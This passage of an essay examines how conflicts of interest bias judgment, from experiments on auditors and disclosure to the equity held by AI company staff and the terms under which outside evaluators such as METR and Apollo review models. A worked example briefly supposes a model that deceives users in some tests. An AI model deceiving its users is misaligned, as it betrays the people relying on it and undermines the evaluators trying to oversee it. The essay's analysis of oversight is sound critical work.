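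King presented this as an answer to Bazerman's claim that auditors cannot be objective while clients pay them. It shows that the bias isn't inevitable, at least in a simple game. But group loyalty helped because the group expected its members to be careful. In an accounting firm that rewards its partners for keeping clients, loyalty to the firm's norms could make the bias worse.

### Does misconduct go unnoticed when it grows slowly?

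The best-known experiments on overlooking other people's wrongdoing concern the slippery slope. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people a series of photographs of jars of coins, each with an estimate of the coins' value. Participants approved or rejected each estimate. To approve one, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true value.

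Every jar held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to the same level. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the sudden jump.

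Gino and Bazerman paid approvers 4% of any estimate they approved, which was meant to resemble an auditor's conflict of interest. But the computer also checked one decision in ten and fined people $5 if they had approved an estimate that was too inaccurate. Approving such an estimate at $14 earned 56 cents and carried an expected fine of 50 cents. The expected gain was therefore only six cents, which gave participants little reason to overlook the error.

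In a second study, participants who had seen 12 rounds of estimates then valued the jars themselves and earned money only if they were accurate. Those who had seen the estimates rise gradually put the value at $11.14 on average, and the others at $10.23. Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that the gradual rise had partly changed what people believed. However, someone who trusted the estimates might reasonably have used them to learn what a jar of coins is worth, which would be a mistake about the coins' value rather than blindness to misconduct.

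The finding is now in serious doubt. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication that did not confirm the original results, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. His statement appears in Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page on which researchers account for the data in papers they wrote with Gino. He was very probably referring to Fong and colleagues' (2025) replication of the first study, which is listed in FLoRA Replication Atlas' *Studies published in the 2020s*, part of a catalogue of repeated experiments. The catalogue's list for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* records one replication of the 2009 paper, which failed.

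The matter is hard to settle from the original data. According to the Many Co-Authors page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper, and Bazerman has neither the raw data nor what he would need to reproduce the results.

*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (2020) describes an experiment in which working auditors evaluated executives' decisions. The auditors did not react to the slippery slope, but they saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a bad example. This leaves little experimental support for Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's story of the auditor whose client behaves slightly worse each year.

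A separate claim is that people slide gradually into wrongdoing of their own. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments in which David Welsh and colleagues found that people cheated more when the temptation grew gradually. But in four experiments on bribery, which Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, participants were more likely to act corruptly when the opportunity came all at once than when they approached it in steps.

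### Other failed replications and the Gino case

Two more papers by Gino, Lisa Shu and Bazerman have the same problem. In 2010 the three reported that people judge a decision as less ethical when it turns out badly, especially if they can identify the victim. This would matter for motivated blindness because watchdogs who wait for harm would overlook reckless decisions that happened to turn out well. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore, Hu and Bazerman, 2025) reports a preregistered replication whose main analysis did not confirm the result. Bazerman has withdrawn his support for the 2010 paper too.

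The other paper, *Dishonest Deed, Clear Conscience* (2011), reported that people who cheat become more willing to excuse cheating and more likely to forget moral rules. In May 2025, Bazerman wrote on the Many Co-Authors site that a replication of the paper's second study had failed and that he no longer stood by its claims. This also weakens the three-phase model of ethical fading, which relies on self-serving memory.

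Small studies often fail to replicate for ordinary reasons, so a failed replication is not evidence of fraud. The misconduct case against Gino concerns four other papers, including the retracted one on signing at the top. In 2023 a Harvard Business School committee concluded that she had committed research misconduct in work on those papers. Harvard put her on unpaid leave that June and revoked her tenure in May 2025.

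Gino denies falsifying data. She sued Harvard and the *Data Colada* bloggers in August 2023. A federal judge dismissed her defamation claims in September 2024 but let her pursue claims that Harvard had broken its contract with her. In his book about the affair, *Inside an Academic Scandal* (2025), Bazerman notes that she still maintains her innocence.

Bazerman also examines his own part in the scandal. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal* describes his part as complicity through too much trust. Motivated blindness is one possible explanation, because a co-author gains from an impressive result and has little reason to look for faults in it. But researchers routinely rely on colleagues to collect data honestly, and many have never had cause to regret it.

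Gino did not co-write the 2010 paper on auditors and agents, so none of this bears directly on its results. But those results come from small samples and a single team, and the auditor result in particular needs a large preregistered replication.

### Does disclosing a conflict help?

Disclosure is a popular remedy because it is easy and lets people keep their conflicts of interest. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who could look more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Some estimators learned that their adviser would earn more from a high estimate.

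Advisers who profited from accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who profited from high estimates suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they made higher estimates and earned less money.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In both cases, the adviser presumably distorts her advice knowingly. But when the bias is sincere, a client who learns from disclosure that the adviser may lean one way still needs to know how far, and Moore and colleagues' agents badly underestimated the size of their own bias.

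Later research suggests that the harm depends on how disclosure is handled. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

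A field experiment found that disclosure did little harm but also little good. In *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* (2021), Susannah Rose, Sah and colleagues studied 1,903 patients, some of whom received a letter about their doctor's industry payments before an appointment. The letters made patients better informed but had no detectable effect on their trust in the doctor or on whether they kept the appointment. The researchers did not test whether the doctors' advice changed, so the study doesn't show whether disclosure makes real advisers more biased.

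The advisers in the coin experiment also could not give up their conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Having to disclose it led more of them to turn it down, and their advice became less biased. This effect depends on the conflict being easy to refuse. A commission may be, but an AI company's shares may not be when they make up much of an employee's pay.

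## Employees and funders of AI companies

No published study appears to have measured how shares, salaries or loyalty affect safety judgments inside an AI company. Applying bounded ethicality to these companies therefore relies on analogy, mostly with experiments in which people played the role of agents for small sums or auditors judged invented accounts. The analogy is reasonable because AI companies also ask their staff for judgments that could cost the company money. But the bias could be larger at AI companies because the stakes are larger, or smaller because staff know how much depends on being right.

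### What staff and founders have at stake

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That is an average of nearly $44 million each, though early employees probably hold far more than recent ones. Most holders must wait up to 180 days before selling (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), so an employee who wants to end the conflict of interest by selling may not be able to yet.

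Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reported the pledge in January, when *Forbes* estimated that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion. At the November offer price, the pledged shares alone were worth $112 billion. Canelakes notes that the pledges are not legally binding. Even founders who honour them will keep shares worth about $4 billion each on average, so they will still have a large personal stake.

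Fore reported in February that OpenAI was paying its workers an average of $1.5 million in stock. Google's AI researchers receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet also earns money from advertising and many other businesses, so delaying one AI model would probably affect its share price less than a similar delay would affect the value of OpenAI's stock.

Anthropic has reportedly begun asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that one candidate admitted to answering that they would not be happy. The question may put off people who care mainly about money, but it is a weak test of bias. Candidates have an obvious reason to say what the company wants to hear, and even a sincere answer only predicts how they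 would behave. The question also describes a clear sacrifice, whereas bias is more likely to matter when the evidence is ambiguous.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety evaluator holds $5 million in shares and expects that delaying a new model would cut the share price by 4%. A delay would cost her $200,000, about half a year's base salary for a senior engineer at Anthropic. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that managers will follow her advice, recommending a delay has an expected cost to her of $50,000.

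She may never do this calculation, and if she did, she might still recommend the delay. A greater worry is that her stake may affect how she reads the evidence. If the model tries to deceive its users in three tests out of 1,000, she has to decide whether it has a dangerous tendency or the test was badly designed. She could lean towards blaming the test without feeling any temptation.

Her shares also give her a reason to be careful. If an immediate release carried a 10% chance of an accident that would halve the share price, the expected loss would be 5%, which is more than the delay would cost her. But she can't lose more than her $5 million, however many other people the accident harms. Her shares give her too little reason to worry about harm that falls mostly on outsiders, or that happens after she has sold them.

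Giving shares away doesn't necessarily reduce the amount at stake. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges. If the evaluator pledges half her shares, she keeps $2.5 million and her chosen charities can expect $10 million. A 4% fall would then cost her $100,000 and the charities $400,000. She might care less about their loss than her own, but wanting to protect a charity's income feels generous, which could make the bias harder to notice.

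If the company paid her only in cash, she would have no shares to protect, but some bias would probably remain. She would still depend on her employer for a salary and on her colleagues for friendship and respect. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, agents were biased even when paid a flat fee, though we can't tell from those results how much paying the evaluator in cash would reduce her bias.

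### Should safety staff hold shares?

Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, objects that AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether new models are safe. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building models. The best argument for paying evaluators in cash is that it works whether or not they can detect their own bias, and implies nothing about their honesty. Paying 50 evaluators $600,000 a year each in cash instead of shares would require an extra $30 million a year, which is small next to the roughly $81 billion Anthropic raised from its share sale.

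One argument against the proposal is that shares can make a warning more believable. An evaluator who recommends a delay that will cost her $200,000 presumably means it. A commenter on Scholl's post makes this point but concludes that, given how companies actually operate, they should ideally still pay risk evaluators in cash. Shares also make good news less believable, because an evaluator who calls a model safe is protecting her own money. This loss of credibility seems more important, since companies usually want evaluators' reports to reassure people.

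Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He worried that it could bias his judgment and that what was best for a shareholder might not be best for the world, but he planned to accept the equity for the time being.

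His reasons included the good he could do by donating the money, but also his family, his security and his freedom to choose later work. That freedom could also help with safety, since someone with savings can more easily resign in protest. In the original post, he said he would try to remain financially comfortable with leaving Anthropic or with its shares losing value. He was also unsure what general rule to support. If safety staff gave up equity without equivalent cash, for example, talented researchers might choose better-paid work on making models more powerful.

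Carlsmith said he would keep consulting colleagues and friends, and would give up the equity if he concluded that he should. This is more candid than claiming to be immune to bias, but it leaves the decision with the person whose judgment is in question. He could strengthen the plan by writing down beforehand what would make him give up the equity, and asking someone with no stake in the company to tell him when those conditions were met.

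An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion doubted that personal equity added much to their bias. The employee had pledged half of the equity to charity and expected to give away most of the rest. Colleagues with far more equity planned to support similar causes, so those causes would gain from Anthropic's success whether or not this employee owned shares. The employee therefore thought that refusing equity would remove only a small part of the bias, and that social and professional surroundings had a much larger effect.

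This is a good reason not to expect too much from cash pay, but it does little to show that the employee's judgment is safe, because it implies that a whole group of colleagues has a charitable reason to want the company to succeed. The employee also reported never noticing the equity's influence when arguing for commercially costly measures. Another participant pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to trust this self-assessment.

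### Can responsible employees make an irresponsible company?

Some critics think the main problem is how companies hire and organise people. A company may select staff who worry little about catastrophic risks, or who dislike speaking up. It may keep information about dangers within one team. Employees may also expect to be replaced if they refuse risky work, so everyone goes along even though they would all prefer to stop. All of this can happen without a deliberate plan, and without anyone misreading the evidence.

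An OpenAI employee gave this some support in an online discussion, writing that many people who worry about AI catastrophe refuse to join the company and that others leave because they feel sidelined. If selection is the main problem, paying evaluators in cash won't solve it, because the people most likely to object won't be there. But the argument is hard to test, because when a company is found not to screen applicants for their views, a critic can still suggest that it does so indirectly by hiring for "culture fit".

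Employees can answer that leaving would make things worse. If a careful company slows down or goes bankrupt, a less careful rival may take its place. A successful company can also pay for safety research, show that precautions are affordable and argue for better laws. This may well be true of some companies, but employees at several of them seem to believe it of their own, and they can't all work for the most careful one.

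A sound reason for staying and a rationalisation can be worded identically. An argument can suit the person making it and still be true, and the size of someone's shareholding isn't evidence of whether a rival would behave worse. It is more useful to ask whether employees apply the argument consistently. If they think it justifies their own company's risks, they should accept it from a rival's staff too, or explain what makes the rival different. They should also be able to describe something their company might do that would persuade them to leave.

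### Funders whose money comes from AI companies

The same wealth may soon pay for much of the work of checking on AI companies. Canelakes reports that *TechCrunch* estimated Anthropic's employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares and the company would add about $53 billion. If only 1% of the combined amount went to AI safety, that would be $760 million.

Some employees will give to nonprofits directly, and others will rely on organisations that advise donors, such as Longview Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the close ties between these groups. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to one of Anthropic's founders. Karnofsky has observed that Anthropic's employees could become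 major donors to the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Transformer also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses, because Coefficient is its main funder.

Critics worry that donors will give much more to groups whose work suits the AI industry, such as those that test models or study how to control them, than to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to stop development. The head of PauseAI's American branch has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. But donors could favour the same groups without meaning to protect anyone. Someone who has chosen to work at an AI company probably thinks a pause is a bad idea, and so sees a group that campaigns for one as a bad use of money.

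Nonprofits may also adapt to a donor's interests without being asked. Suppose a nonprofit expects a gift of $20 million in Anthropic shares. A 4% fall in the share price would cost it $800,000, so while it waits for the gift, it has a reason to avoid causing one. If it sold the shares as soon as it received them, it would no longer have that stake, but it could still hope for further gifts.

One reply to these worries is that Anthropic's staff and many safety researchers shared an outlook before the money existed, so donations may follow agreement rather than create it. Thousands of new donors could also make nonprofits less dependent on Coefficient, which supplies so much of the field's funding that it has publicly asked for more funders. This would help less if the new donors all followed Coefficient's advice. People who work in AI know the subject well, and refusing their money might leave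 important work undone. Much of the money may also go to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention.

Recipients can protect themselves by refusing some gifts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from those companies' employees.

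Medical research is the closest case that has been measured. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a Cochrane review of 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 34% more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. For example, if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, so an outsider who checked only their methods could easily have missed the difference.

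The review doesn't show how much of this bias was unnoticed. A company may deliberately compare its drug with a weak alternative or withhold a disappointing result. It may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs it has good reason to think will work, which would produce favourable results without any bias. A drug company also typically has more control over a trial than an Anthropic employee has over a nonprofit. The comparison is better evidence for limiting sponsors' control than for any particular account of what donors or researchers are thinking.

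### Who hires, pays and edits the judge?

Remedies inside a company have limits. Recusal works when someone without a stake can take over, but such a person is hard to find where nearly everyone holds shares. Employees can't divest until they are allowed to sell, and even then they may be due to receive more shares. Paying evaluators in cash doesn't remove the conflicts of the executives they advise, who usually hold much more equity. These limits are a reason to bring in outsiders, but outsiders can have conflicts too if the company hires them, pays them or edits what they write.

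In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

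METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, but someone has to decide what is too sensitive to publish, and the people deciding have an interest in the outcome. METR at least had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

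METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This is evidence that METR can publish an unwelcome finding, but it doesn't yet show that METR could publish one that would stop a release.

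A company can also end access that it grants voluntarily. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has disclosed, and might fail the independence rules for accountants. METR's refusal of company money doesn't answer this objection, because loyalty can affect judgment without payment.

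OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that study AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive.

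*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms of Apollo's work with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That keeps readers from mistaking an omission for a clean result, but employees may still hesitate to report a problem if their employer has to confirm what they said.

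Goodfire has a different conflict. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has more to lose from a bad relationship with a client that might one day buy it.

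The next step will resemble financial auditing more closely. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January.

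An auditor that a company chooses, pays and can replace has the same reason to please its client that Arthur Andersen had. Banning the auditor from selling the company other services, as the SEC partly did in 2000, would reduce that conflict, but the company would still pay the audit fee. A stronger arrangement would have an outside body choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on all six companies and guarantee their contracts for several years. The auditors would also need the right to publish unfavourable findings and to say when a company had removed the supporting evidence.
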